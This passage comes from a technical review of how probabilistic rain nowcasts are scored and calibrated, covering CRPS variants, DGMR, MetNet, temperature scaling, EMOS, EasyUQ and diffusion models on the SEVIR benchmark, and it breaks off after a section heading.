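Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) show in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that a pooled score is proper but not strictly proper, so some wrong forecasts score as well as correct ones. If the rain always falls in the left cell of a block and the forecast always puts the same amount in the right cell, both pooled scores are perfect. Per-cell CRPS penalizes this error, so it makes sense to report it alongside the pooled scores.

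The energy score and the variogram score assess a whole field at once. According to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), they are the usual choices for ensembles. The energy score is CRPS with the difference between two amounts replaced by the distance between two maps:

$$\text{mean}\,\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\text{mean}\,\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Here $y$ is the observed map, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all cells.

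The variogram score compares differences between cells. For each pair of cells $i$ and $j$, it takes the average difference between them in the forecast and subtracts the observed difference:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Big(\text{mean}\,|X_i-X_j|^p-|y_i-y_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

The tester chooses the power $p$ and the weights $w_{ij}$, and can give nearby pairs more weight. The scores below are for the two-cell example with linked rain, using $p=1$ and counting the pair once with a weight of 1.

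| Score | Linked forecast | Independent forecast | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-cell CRPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | Wrong links between cells |
| Average-pooled CRPS | 1.00 | 1.25 | Rain in the wrong part of the block |
| Max-pooled CRPS | 1.00 | 1.25 | The wrong number of wet cells |
| Energy score | 1.41 | 1.71 | None, given enough cases |
| Variogram score | 0 | 4 | The same excess of rain in every cell |

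The energy score is strictly proper, but Pic and colleagues cite experiments in which it responded more to errors in the mean than to wrong correlations, and became worse at telling forecasts apart as the number of variables grew. Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to overcome this, but adding 3 mm/h to every cell of every member leaves that score unchanged. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) also notes that the variogram score loses sensitivity when variables are strongly uncorrelated.

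*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) rated the energy score more favourably. In a statistical test of the difference between the scores of correct and incorrect forecasts, the energy score detected wrong correlations better than the variogram score did. Both findings can be right, because a small difference in average score is easy to detect if it varies little from case to case.

Pooled CRPS seems the most practical choice for rain nowcasts because its result is in mm/h and applies to a definite scale, such as the size of a river catchment. The variogram score for a full UK radar map would involve almost two trillion pairs of cells, although a tester could use only nearby pairs.

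### The U-Net's blurred maps

The U-Net shows how a single forecast can hide uncertainty by blurring. Ravuri and colleagues trained it on absolute error, with extra weight on heavy rain. When a shower's position is uncertain, forecasting moderate rain over a wide area can give a lower weighted error than forecasting a sharp shower in one place.

The researchers measured the blur with a power spectrum, which gives the amount of variation in a map at each spatial scale. At 30 minutes, the U-Net's maps had as much variation as radar coarsened to 8 km squares, and at 90 minutes, only as much as radar coarsened to 32 km squares. Coarsening to 32 km turns a uniform 20 mm/h shower 4 km across into about 0.3 mm/h over the whole square. The axial attention network's maps matched radar coarsened to 16 km at 90 minutes. DGMR and pysteps kept about as much fine detail as the radar.

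Per-cell scores can favour blurred forecasts because they penalise a misplaced shower twice, once where the rain fell and once where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. For example, if 8 mm/h falls in the first of two cells and none in the second, a forecast that puts the 8 mm/h in the second cell is wrong in both.

| Forecast for the two cells | Sum of per-cell errors | Error of the average | Error of the maximum |
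|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced: 0 and 8 mm/h | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred: 4 and 4 mm/h | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Dry: 0 and 0 mm/h | 8 | 4 | 8 |

For single forecasts, these errors equal the CRPS. A forecast of no rain gets a better per-cell score than one that puts the shower a kilometre out of place. Averaging over the block removes this penalty but gives the displaced shower and the blur the same score, whereas their scores differ when the block maximum is used.

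CSI didn't show the blur either. In the UK test, all three neural networks had a higher CSI than pysteps. The preprint describes a version of DGMR trained without discriminators, using only the penalty on the average of six members. It had the best CSI of all the versions, but a much worse CRPS and an unrealistic power spectrum.

A realistic spectrum doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, because the spectrum contains no information about where the rain is. Moving every shower 100 km leaves the spectrum almost unchanged. The pysteps spectrum matches the observed one partly by design, since pysteps adds noise with the same spectrum as the latest radar map.

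### Too little spread

DGMR's members had realistic detail but were too similar to each other. In the preprint, Ravuri and colleagues use rank histograms to show that DGMR was underdispersed compared with pysteps. DGMR could still get a good CRPS, since CRPS penalises narrow forecasts only lightly.

The comparison with pysteps is more reliable than the shape of either histogram alone, because the researchers couldn't weight the histograms to correct for the extra rainy cases, as they did with the other scores. They also sampled cases partly based on the rain that fell after the forecast began, which can distort the histogram of even a calibrated ensemble. A later section on test sets covers this effect.

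DGMR's training may have caused the narrowness. The radar archive contains only one future for each past, so training does little to make the generator produce several. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter, 2022) describes this problem in networks that reconstruct images such as medical scans, and proves that a squared-error penalty on the average of a few samples makes the problem worse. If $P$ independent samples each have variance $s^2$, their average has variance $s^2/P$, which adds to the expected penalty, so the penalty is lowest when all the samples are identical.

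DGMR's penalty uses absolute error, but for a bell curve the effect is similar. The expected penalty for six members with the correct spread is $\sqrt{7/6}$ times (about 8% higher than) the penalty for six identical members at the centre. This creates a modest incentive to reduce spread, which the discriminators may offset. Bendel and colleagues did not study DGMR, so the explanation is plausible but untested. They reward spread during training and adjust the reward until averaging several samples reduces the error as much as it would in a calibrated ensemble.

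In the journal version of the DGMR paper, Ravuri and colleagues widen the ensemble without retraining the network. They draw the random inputs from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. They also multiply each member's starting radar maps by a single random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. They report that these changes made the reliability diagrams and rank histogram at least as good as those of the rival methods.

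Newer systems often have the same problem. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* calls underdispersion common in radar nowcast ensembles, and its own system was about equally underdispersed at all lead times. *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports a nearly flat rank histogram for 30 members at 10 minutes. By 60 minutes, the histogram had an excess at the high end, at 2.3 times the flat level. It was almost the same on a 4 km grid as on a 1 km grid, so the fine grid wasn't the cause.

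### What 56 forecasters preferred

Ravuri and colleagues also asked 56 Met Office forecasters to rank nowcasts from DGMR, pysteps and the axial attention network by accuracy and value. Each forecaster ranked the nowcasts for 20 different cases, ten with rain above 5 mm/h and ten with rain above 10 mm/h. For each case they saw the latest radar map, the rain observed 30, 60 and 90 minutes later, and one forecast from each method, without knowing which was which.

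Forecasters ranked DGMR first in 88% of the cases with rain above 5 mm/h and 89% of those with rain above 10 mm/h (89% and 90% in the journal version). The 95% confidence interval for the first group, 86–92%, is about as wide as it would be if all 560 rankings were independent. But each forecaster supplied ten, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, though not enough to change the result.

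The forecasters noticed differences that the usual scores did not show. In a case of heavy showers over eastern Scotland, DGMR, the U-Net and the axial attention network had similar CSI, but 93% of the forecasters ranked DGMR first. DeepMind (2021) acknowledged in its announcement that future work would need more ways to assess performance. In interviews, forecasters praised DGMR's detail and its outline of the rain area. Those who sometimes preferred another model said that DGMR's heavy rain weakened by the 90-minute mark and that DGMR had difficulty with isolated showers.

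This is strong evidence that a typical DGMR forecast resembled the rain that followed, in the ways forecasters care about, more closely than forecasts from competing models did. But it is only weak evidence about DGMR's probabilities, because each forecaster saw one DGMR forecast per case and couldn't tell whether the other 19 members were nearly identical to it or very different.

Judging single members can even favour an ensemble with too little spread. Suppose the outcome and the members of a calibrated ensemble are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and a second system always forecasts the mean of that distribution. A judge who sees one forecast from each system and picks the one closer to the outcome will prefer the system with no spread 65% of the time. The forecasters considered more than distance and criticised the axial attention maps as "too bland". But nothing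 in their task would have led them to mark DGMR down for having too little spread.

Ravuri and colleagues argue that giving each forecaster different cases averages out the uncertainty in the predictions. That works for judging the quality of a typical ensemble member. To judge the spread, forecasters would need to see several members for the same case, or use the ensemble to give probabilities that the researchers could compare with what happened.

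The study provides even less evidence about the axial attention network's probabilities, because its maps showed only the most likely class of rain in each cell. The Met Office's chief forecaster had chosen these maps in a pilot because the network's random draws were grainy. In the example cell with a 60% chance of no rain, such a map would show no rain and give no sign of the 40% chance of rain. "Too bland" is a fair criticism of the map, but the distribution behind it could still be well calibrated.

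The forecasters also judged with hindsight, which they don't have when they decide whether to issue a warning. Because the researchers chose cases with heavy rain, the rankings provide little information about false alarms on quieter days.

The DGMR paper also reports relative economic value, which does use the whole ensemble. For 90-minute rainfall totals on 4 km squares, DGMR with 20 members had the highest value of the methods compared. However, this measure can also miss poor calibration, for the reason given earlier.

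## Correcting a neural network that overstated its confidence

The axial attention network that was compared with DGMR is one of several networks that output probabilities for classes of rain rate instead of rain maps. Testers can easily check these probabilities one threshold at a time, and if they are poorly calibrated, developers can try to correct them without retraining the network.

### A probability for each class of rain

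*MetNet* (Sønderby, Espeholt and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design at Google for forecasts of US rain up to eight hours ahead. The network divides rain rates into 512 classes, each 0.2 mm/h wide, and puts everything above 102.4 mm/h in the last one. It computes a score for each class in each cell. The softmax function then raises $e$ to each of a cell's scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 100%.

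The chance of exceeding a threshold is the sum of the probabilities of all the classes above it. Suppose a simpler network gives a cell a 60% chance of less than 0.2 mm/h, 25% of 0.2–1 mm/h, 10% of 1–4 mm/h and 5% of more than 4 mm/h. The chance of exceeding 1 mm/h is then 15%.

Narrow classes describe the distribution more finely but make training harder, as *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) notes. MetNet's classes are equally wide, so most of them cover heavy rain that rarely falls. Ravuri and colleagues therefore made the 32 classes in their axial attention network narrow for light rain and wide for heavy rain. *PARDIG* (2026) estimates current rain from satellite data with a network that uses 14 classes of unequal width. One covers 25 to 35 mm/h, so calculating the chance of exceeding 30 mm/h requires assuming how the probability is spread within that class.

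These networks are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the logarithmic score applied to classes. That score is local, so a forecast gets no more credit for putting probability in the class next to the observed one than for putting it ten classes away.

Google still uses MetNet models. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) describes Global MetNet, which forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead worldwide and serves millions of people through Google Search. In August 2026, Google still described MetNet as vital to its nowcasting. Its newer global weather model represents uncertainty differently, by sampling 64 ensemble members (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*).

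Agrawal and colleagues test Global MetNet mainly with CSI, so they convert each probability to a yes or a no. For each rain rate and lead time, they use the cut-off that gave the highest CSI on an earlier year of data. These cut-offs tend to be low. Suppose 100 cells each have a 30% chance of heavy rain, and 30 of them get it. Marking all 100 gives a CSI of 30/100 = 0.30, while marking a random half gives about 15/65 = 0.23. The map with the higher CSI shows heavy rain in more than three times as many cells as get it, even though the probabilities are correct. Global MetNet's maps overpredict heavy rain, and Agrawal and colleagues say that choosing cut-offs by CSI makes this bias worse.

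Tuning the cut-off hides poor calibration in the CSI, as it does in relative economic value. A forecast of 60% instead of 30% in those 100 cells would have given the same map and CSI.

### Why the top class is not enough

Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025), in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, measured and corrected miscalibration in a network at Vaisala, a Finnish maker of weather instruments. The network has 21 million weights and 12 rain classes, the highest for rain above 10 mm/h. Its inputs include US radar maps, satellite images and a weather model's rain forecast. The researchers left the network unchanged and fitted corrections to its output, using data from a different period than its training data. They tested the corrections on another 47,000 samples of 64 by 64 cells, which gives more than 190 million cells but far fewer independent cases.

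The usual measure in image classification is the expected calibration error. It compares only the probability of the most likely class, called the top class, with how often that class turns out to be right. Testers group forecasts by this probability and average the gaps across groups, weighting each by its number of forecasts. This measure can miss serious errors in rain forecasts. Suppose the simpler network issues its example forecast many times, with these results.

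| Rain rate | Stated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 mm/h | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2–1 mm/h | 25% | 10% |
| 1–4 mm/h | 10% | 10% |
| Above 4 mm/h | 5% | 20% |

The most likely class is correct 60% of the time, as forecast, so the expected calibration error is zero. But rain above 4 mm/h occurs four times as often as forecast. Kurki and colleagues give the example of a winter road manager, who needs to know the chances of both 1 mm and 10 mm of snow, whichever class is most likely.

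Checking each class separately would reveal the error but not how far the probability was misplaced. If the extra 15 percentage points of observed rain had fallen in the 1–4 mm/h class instead of the top one, the class-by-class gaps would have been the same size, but the forecast would have been much less misleading.

Kurki and colleagues therefore check the chance of exceeding each threshold. Their expected thresholded calibration error is

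$$\text{ETCE}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac1B\,|o_{bk}-p_{bk}|,$$

where $K$ is the number of thresholds and $B$ the number of bins for the stated chance. In bin $b$ at threshold $k$, $p_{bk}$ is the average stated chance and $o_{bk}$ is how often the rain exceeded the threshold. The measure is the average vertical distance from the diagonal in a set of reliability diagrams, one for each threshold.

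The example forecast uses only one bin at each threshold. The gaps in those bins are 0, 15 and 15 percentage points at 0.2, 1 and 4 mm/h, so the average error is 0.10. If the extra rain had fallen in the 1–4 mm/h class, the error would have been 0.05.

The Vaisala network's error was 0.079 with 20 bins, so its stated chances were off by about 8 percentage points on average. Kurki and colleagues call the network overconfident, using the word for any stated chance that is too high. In the three bins they plot for 1.5 mm/h, with stated chances of 5–10%, 45–50% and 85–90%, rain exceeded the threshold less often than stated. On a reliability diagram this is over-forecasting, whereas overconfidence in the meteorological sense would make the low chances too low.

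### Temperature scaling and its variants

Temperature scaling divides every class score by the same temperature $T$ before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. The next table shows the effect on two cells with three classes each: dry, light rain and heavy rain.

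| Original probabilities (dry, light, heavy) | Chance of any rain at $T=0.5$ | At $T=1$ | At $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 4% | 20% | 41% |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 98% | 90% | 80% |

If a network overstates both low and high chances of rain, no single temperature can fix both. Flattening lowers the high chances but raises the low ones, and sharpening does the opposite. This may be why temperature scaling didn't help the Vaisala network.

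Local temperature scaling uses a small extra network to set a temperature for each cell from its class scores. Selective scaling uses a classifier to predict whether the top class is wrong, and flattens the distribution only where an error is likely. The Vaisala versions of both could also account for lead time.

| Correction | Fitted weights | ETCE | F1 at 1 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.079 | 0.565 |
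| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.080 | 0.565 |
| Local, without lead time | 2,107 | 0.096 | 0.573 |
| Local, with lead time | 2,143 | 0.082 | 0.564 |
| Selective, small classifier | 3,254 | 0.060 | 0.564 |
| Selective, large classifier | 3,728,550 | 0.062 | 0.567 |

The correction with the best F1 had the worst calibration. F1 measures the accuracy of yes/no forecasts and always ranks them in the same order as CSI. An F1 of 0.565 corresponds to a CSI of 0.39.

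Selective scaling reduced the calibration error by almost a quarter, and a classifier with over a thousand times as many weights did no better. One plausible reason selective scaling worked is that it leaves most dry cells unchanged, because the most likely class there is "dry" and usually right. In wet cells, the most likely of the 12 narrow classes is often wrong, even when the forecast is close. Flattening the distribution there lowers high chances of rain, which fits the finding that calibration improved most where the forecast chance was high.

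### How far to trust the measure

Kurki and colleagues give each bin equal weight because weighting by the number of forecasts would let dry cells dominate the average. The choice also affects the result for the airport forecaster with the 1,000 stated chances, whose gaps of 5, 10 and 15 percentage points average 10 points with equal weights but 7 when weighted by the number of forecasts.

Because the measure weights all bins equally, it can also improve when the most common forecasts get worse. Suppose 95% of forecasts are in the lowest of 20 bins. If a correction widens the gap in that bin by 2 percentage points and narrows the gaps in the other 19 by 2 points each, the measure falls by 0.018. That is about the improvement selective scaling achieved, but calibration would be worse for 95% of forecasts. This may not have happened in the Vaisala test, but we can't rule it out from the average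 alone.

The number of bins also affects the error. With 20 bins instead of three, the airport forecaster would leave 17 empty, and counting their gaps as zero would reduce the error from 0.10 to 0.015. The usual problems with wide and narrow bins also apply, and random gaps in nearly empty bins always add to the error because the formula uses absolute differences.

A more basic problem is that calibration error is not a proper score. Always forecasting the climatological chance of rain gives an error near zero, given enough cases. A forecaster can also improve a bad record with dishonest forecasts. If it rained on only three of ten days with a stated chance of 50%, saying 50% on the next four days when rain is certain brings the record to seven out of 14 and the calibration error for that bin to zero. Under the Brier score, each of those four forecasts would receive a penalty of 0.25.

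F1 barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring, because a correction that moved every forecast towards the long-run frequency would have made wet cells harder to tell from dry ones. But F1 covers only one rain threshold and one probability cut-off. Reporting the Brier score at each threshold, or CRPS, before and after correction would have shown whether the probabilities improved overall. These scores would also have tested temperature scaling more fairly, because developers typically fit it by minimising the logarithmic score, which might have improved even though the calibration error didn't.

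### A rival network that needed sharpening

Ravuri and colleagues adjusted the axial attention network by trying several temperatures on validation data and choosing the one with the best CRPS, a proper score. That temperature, 0.5, sharpened the distributions, whereas selective scaling flattens them.

The network's training may explain the difference. To improve forecasts of heavy rain, the researchers multiplied the penalty in each cell by a weight, the square root of the observed rain rate. The network then minimizes its expected penalty by giving each rain rate a probability proportional to its true chance times its weight. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 1 mm/h and a 20% chance of 9 mm/h. The weights are 1 and 3, so the network should learn to predict 57% and 43%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 64% and 36%, which are closer to the true chances. The training data also contained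 extra cases of heavy rain, which is another reason the network would overstate its probability.

But sharpening can also make this bias worse. If both amounts had a true chance of 50%, the network would learn to predict 25% and 75%, and a temperature of 0.5 would change these to 10% and 90%. Dividing each probability by its class's weight, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%, would exactly undo the weights' effect in both cases.

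### Correcting an ensemble from past forecasts

Meteorologists have long corrected ensembles in a similar way, by fitting a statistical model to past forecasts and observations. One common method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the ensemble members with a single probability distribution whose centre and width depend on them.

In *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model for probabilistic quantitative precipitation*, Baran and Nemoda model rainfall with a gamma distribution, which covers only positive amounts and has a long upper tail. They shift it to the left and then censor it, which means moving all the probability below zero to zero itself. The simplest gamma distribution is an exponential curve. If its mean is 3 mm, shifting it left by 1.5 mm and censoring it gives a 39% chance of no rain and a 22% chance of more than 3 mm.

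In their model, the mean of the unshifted curve is a constant plus a weighted sum of the ensemble members, and the curve's variance increases with the ensemble mean. They choose the constants and weights that minimise CRPS over a recent period. Minimising the logarithmic score instead made almost all the test scores worse.

The method was tested on 24-hour rain totals from two ensembles. The raw eight-member University of Washington ensemble was poorly calibrated and often forecast too much rain. Correction lowered its CRPS from 2.93 to 2.25 mm. The range of a calibrated eight-member ensemble should contain the observation in 78% of cases. The raw ensemble's range contained it in 68%, and the corrected 78% intervals contained it in 80%. The corrected intervals were also slightly narrower on average than the raw range (8.4 mm against 8.6 mm), so the improvement can't have come simply from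 adding spread.

An 11-member Hungarian ensemble was already well calibrated, and correction lowered its CRPS by only 4%. Its intervals should have contained 83% of observations. They contained 84% before correction and 89% after, so the intervals became less well calibrated.

EMOS is still a standard baseline. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) fits a censored curve of a different shape at each grid point. But such methods base their corrections on one system's past behaviour, so developers may need to refit them whenever the system changes.

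### Turning one forecast into a distribution

The best argument for starting from a single forecast is that the program's past errors show how uncertain its forecasts are. Suppose that whenever a program forecast 2 mm/h for a cell, the rain that followed was 0 mm/h 60% of the time, 4 mm/h 20% of the time and 6 mm/h 20% of the time, as in the hand-scored example. The next time it forecasts 2 mm/h, a user can replace that single value with this distribution, which lowers the average CRPS from 2.4 to 1.28 mm/h without an ensemble.

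Few past forecasts have the same value, so it helps to learn from similar ones too. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that does this. The method assumes that the chance of exceeding any threshold stays the same or rises as the forecast rises, and it estimates those chances by isotonic regression at each threshold. CORP uses the same procedure for reliability diagrams, but with the stated chance in place of the forecast amount. EasyUQ has no settings to tune, and it finds the distributions with the lowest CRPS on the past data among all those that satisfy the assumption.

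Walz and colleagues fitted EasyUQ to ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast of 24-hour rain at Frankfurt airport from 2007 to 2014, and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. The scores are CRPS in millimetres.

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 1.125 | 1.294 | 1.412 | 1.686 |
| EasyUQ on the single forecast | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.876 | 1.001 |
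| ECMWF ensemble, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.981 |

EasyUQ beat the ensemble for the first two days, even though an ensemble typically needs 10 to 15 times as much computing power as a single run. However, EasyUQ had an advantage because it learned from the airport's own rain gauge, while the uncorrected ensemble forecasts the average over a grid cell. Walz and colleagues acknowledge this and report that applying the isotonic method to the ensemble gave better forecasts than either.

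*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses EasyUQ to compare models that issue single forecasts. It fits the method to the test data, so each score is the best the model could achieve under EasyUQ's assumption. A forecasting service would do somewhat worse, since it can fit its corrections only to past weather.

The basic version of EasyUQ gives no probability to any amount missing from its archive, so it can't predict record rain. EasyUQ also gives the same distribution every time the forecast is 2 mm/h, whether a steady band or scattered showers are approaching. The spread of a good ensemble can differ between the two.

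### What is missing between cells

Even perfect corrections for every cell don't determine which cells will be wet together. Class-probability networks and EMOS have the same limitation. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that Global MetNet's forecasts of intense rain lack realistic spatial structure.

If users know in advance which area matters, developers can correct the forecast for that area directly. *Radar Maxima* (2025) does this for heavy rain within 40 km of each point. Its statistical model uses ensemble forecasts to predict a near-maximum rainfall amount, which only 5% or 1% of that area exceeds. But these predictions don't give the chance of flooding in a catchment of a different size or shape.

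For whole maps, Walz and colleagues suggest methods such as the Schaake shuffle, which takes spatial patterns from past observations. To make 20 maps, a forecaster draws 20 amounts from each cell's corrected distribution and picks 20 past dates. In every cell, the date with the most rain gets the highest amount, the second wettest date gets the second highest, and so on. The amounts assigned to each date form one map, so cells that were wet together on those dates tend to be wet together in the forecast. If the chosen dates don't resemble the current weather, the maps may give a narrow line of storms the pattern of a broad area of drizzle.

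## Diffusion models on one storm benchmark: good scores with poor calibration

Diffusion models generate whole rain maps, so they don't need to borrow spatial patterns from past dates. DGMR also generates whole maps, but it trains networks against each other, which can make training unstable. Diffusion models are easier to train, and they and the closely related flow models are now the usual choice for generative nowcasting. Developers have tested many of them on SEVIR, a public set of US weather events.

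### From noise to a rain field

To train a flow model, developers mix a real sequence of radar maps with random noise:

$$x_\tau=\tau\,x_1+(1-\tau)\,x_0.$$

Here $x_1$ is the rain that followed, $x_0$ is noise, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean maps). The network receives the mixture, $\tau$ and the radar maps from before the forecast. It learns to predict $x_1-x_0$, the direction from the noise to the real rain, by minimising squared error.

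To make a forecast, a program starts with pure noise, moves a short way in the predicted direction, recalculates the direction, and repeats until $\tau$ reaches 1. The result is one ensemble member. Running the program again with new noise and the same radar maps produces another. Diffusion models in the narrower sense also remove noise step by step, but usually need more steps.

Suppose a cell has equal chances of 0 and 4 mm/h, the noise follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the network is perfectly trained. With four steps, a member that starts at 3 mm/h moves to 2.75, 2.61, 2.85 and finally 4.00. At the start, the noise is unrelated to the outcome, so the direction that minimises squared error points to the mean, 2 mm/h. Later, a value above 2 makes the wet outcome more likely, so the path turns towards 4. In the same way, a member that starts at 1 mm/h ends at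 zero. Apart from a few that start very close to 2, half the members end up wet and half dry, which matches the true chances.

With only one step, every member would end at exactly 2 mm/h, the mean forecast, so the ensemble would have no spread. Taking fewer steps saves time but can make an ensemble too narrow.

### LDCast's flat histograms

Leinonen, Hamann and colleagues (2023) described LDCast, an early diffusion model for rain nowcasting, in *Latent Diffusion Models for Generative Precipitation Nowcasting with Accurate Uncertainty Quantification*. It uses 20 minutes of radar maps to forecast the next 100 minutes in 50 denoising steps. Generating one ensemble member for a 256 km square took about 19 seconds on a graphics processor, much longer than DGMR needs for the whole UK.

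The researchers compared 32-member ensembles from LDCast, DGMR and pysteps on 1,024 cases from Switzerland and its surroundings and 1,024 from northern Germany. They made rank histograms for single cells and for average rain over squares 8 and 64 km wide. LDCast's histograms were the closest to flat at all three scales in both regions. DGMR's were U-shaped. For pysteps, too many observations were higher than every ensemble member at the two smaller scales, and the histogram was U-shaped at 64 km.

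The 64 km result also tests the correlation of rainfall between cells. If rainfall in each member varied independently from cell to cell, the members' averages over large squares would be too similar and the histogram would be U-shaped.

The title's claim of accurate uncertainty therefore has good support, though some of it may come from correcting the forecasts. Before scoring, Leinonen and colleagues adjusted each system's rain amounts using the overall distributions of forecast and observed rain in a separate set of Swiss cases. This can remove a general wet or dry bias that would otherwise tilt the histogram. The German result is stronger evidence, because no German data were used to train the network or derive the adjustment. In Germany, however, the three systems had similar CRPS, and DGMR was considerably better at forecasting where rain would exceed 10 mm/h.

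### What compression and a first guess can remove

LDCast and most later systems save computing time by working with compressed maps. An encoder turns the radar maps into a smaller set of numbers, the diffusion model generates new sets of these numbers, and a decoder turns them back into rain maps. Compression loses some detail, so several different rain maps can have nearly the same compressed version, but an ordinary decoder always returns the same map for a given compressed version.

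Schusterbauer, Wiese and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* that an ensemble varies too little if its decoder produces only one rain map from each compressed version. If the detail lost in compression accounts for a tenth of the variance in a cell, for example, the members' standard deviation is 5% too small. The paper's system, FREUD, uses a flow model as the decoder, so it can produce many rain maps from one compressed version. The variance among these maps was 2.4 times as high in the wettest fifth of events as in the rest.

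On average, though, compression errors seem too small to explain serious miscalibration. In an earlier system, CasCast, compressing and restoring a map changed each cell by an average of about 0.4% of the full data scale. The best single forecasts for the next hour are off by about 2.5% of that scale. Compression matters more in violent storms. For 194 tornado events, CasCast's root mean square reconstruction error was almost five times its overall value.

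*CasCast* (Gong, Bai and colleagues, 2024) has another feature that may narrow its ensemble. Because broad rain areas are more predictable than small details, it uses an existing network, EarthFormer, to make a single blurry forecast and a diffusion model to add the details. All the members share the blurry forecast, so if it puts a rain band in the wrong place, they may all repeat the mistake.

FREUD uses only the observed maps. Schusterbauer and colleagues found a reliability index of 0.135 for FREUD and 0.312 for CasCast, whose histogram was U-shaped. They acknowledge that FREUD is still somewhat overconfident. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the first guess, because the two systems also differ in other ways.

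In theory, a first guess needn't narrow the ensemble. EarthFormer calculates the guess from the same radar maps that the diffusion model receives, so the guess adds no information, and a perfectly trained diffusion model would produce the same distribution with or without it. The narrowing must come from imperfect training. One possible cause is that EarthFormer is more accurate on the storms it was trained on. If developers train both networks on the same storms, the diffusion model can learn to rely too heavily on the guess.

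### The SEVIR comparison

SEVIR covers events in the United States from 2017 to 2019, each on a 384 km square. Its creators deliberately included many storms, as discussed in a later section. The data are vertically integrated liquid, the mass of water in the air above each square metre (in kg/m²), rather than rain rates at the ground. The files store it as values from 0 to 255, and the published CRPS figures use these values divided by 255, so a score of 0.0175 is about 4.5 steps on the stored scale.

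Above the lightest amounts, each step is an increase of 2.6%. Going from 1 to 2 kg/m² takes 27 steps, while going from 10 to 11 takes fewer than four. Like scores in dBZ, these scores give relative differences more weight than scores in mm/h would, and there is no simple way to convert between these scores and those in mm/h.

In *Just Weather Scoring*, Wiese, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2026) compared their system, JWS, with earlier ones. JWS generates radar maps directly, without compression or a first guess, and its training includes CRPS, as described in the next section. One of the earlier systems is FlowCast, a flow model that uses compression but no first guess (Ribeiro and Faganeli Pucer, 2025, *FlowCast*). All the systems use 65 minutes of maps to forecast the next 60. The CSI figures are averages over six thresholds, from about 0.15 to 32 kg/m².

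| System | CRPS | CSI | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthFormer (single forecast) | 0.0251 | 0.431 | – |
| CasCast | 0.0202 | 0.440 | 0.31 |
| FREUD | 0.0190 | 0.386 | 0.14 |
| FlowCast | 0.0182 | 0.465 | 0.68 |
| JWS, 9 million weights | 0.0184 | 0.395 | 0.09 |
| JWS, 94 million weights | 0.0176 | 0.418 | 0.10 |
| JWS, 340 million weights | 0.0175 | 0.418 | 0.19 |
| JWS, 340 million, with guidance | 0.0177 | 0.458 | 0.18 |

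EarthFormer has the best CRPS of the single-forecast networks in the comparison. Because it forecasts one amount per cell, its CRPS of 0.0251 equals its average absolute error. The best ensemble's CRPS is 30% lower, but most of that difference could come from expressing uncertainty rather than from more accurate forecasts. If the outcome follows a bell curve, the CRPS of that curve is on average 29% lower than the absolute error of its centre. Calibrated bell curves centred on forecasts no more accurate than EarthFormer's would therefore score about 0.018. This makes the gap in CRPS weak evidence that the ensembles better predict where storms will go. Without guidance, JWS even has a lower CSI than EarthFormer.

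FlowCast and the smallest JWS model have almost the same CRPS, but FlowCast's reliability index is seven times as high. Half of the index is the share of observations that would have to move to other ranks to flatten the rank histogram, which is 34% for FlowCast. Wiese and colleagues describe FlowCast's histogram as strongly U-shaped. If all the excess is in the two end ranks, about 52% of observations fell outside the ten-member ensemble, compared with 18% for a calibrated ensemble of that size and at most 23% for the smallest JWS model. FlowCast's calibration also got worse as lead time increased.

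Ribeiro and Faganeli Pucer had cited FlowCast's low CRPS as evidence of "superior probabilistic calibration", but they didn't publish a rank histogram.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The group that developed FREUD and JWS also calculated the reliability indices, using the networks that other developers had released. It broke ties at random but doesn't mention setting tiny forecast amounts to zero first, so nearly dry cells may have inflated some of the indices. Random variation probably doesn't explain the gap, because the index typically varied by only about 0.004 when the group evaluated one of its models with different random seeds, on 512 cases each time.

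The 1% gap in CRPS between the two systems doesn't show which is better, because their scores come from different methods. Wiese and colleagues took FlowCast's score from the literature, where Ribeiro and Faganeli Pucer had calculated it by fitting a bell curve to eight members in each cell. For a perfect ensemble drawn from a bell curve, this method makes the score about 8% too high on average, while the usual estimate with ten members makes it 10% too high. The difference between these two errors is larger than the gap between the systems.

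### How a proper score can hide poor calibration

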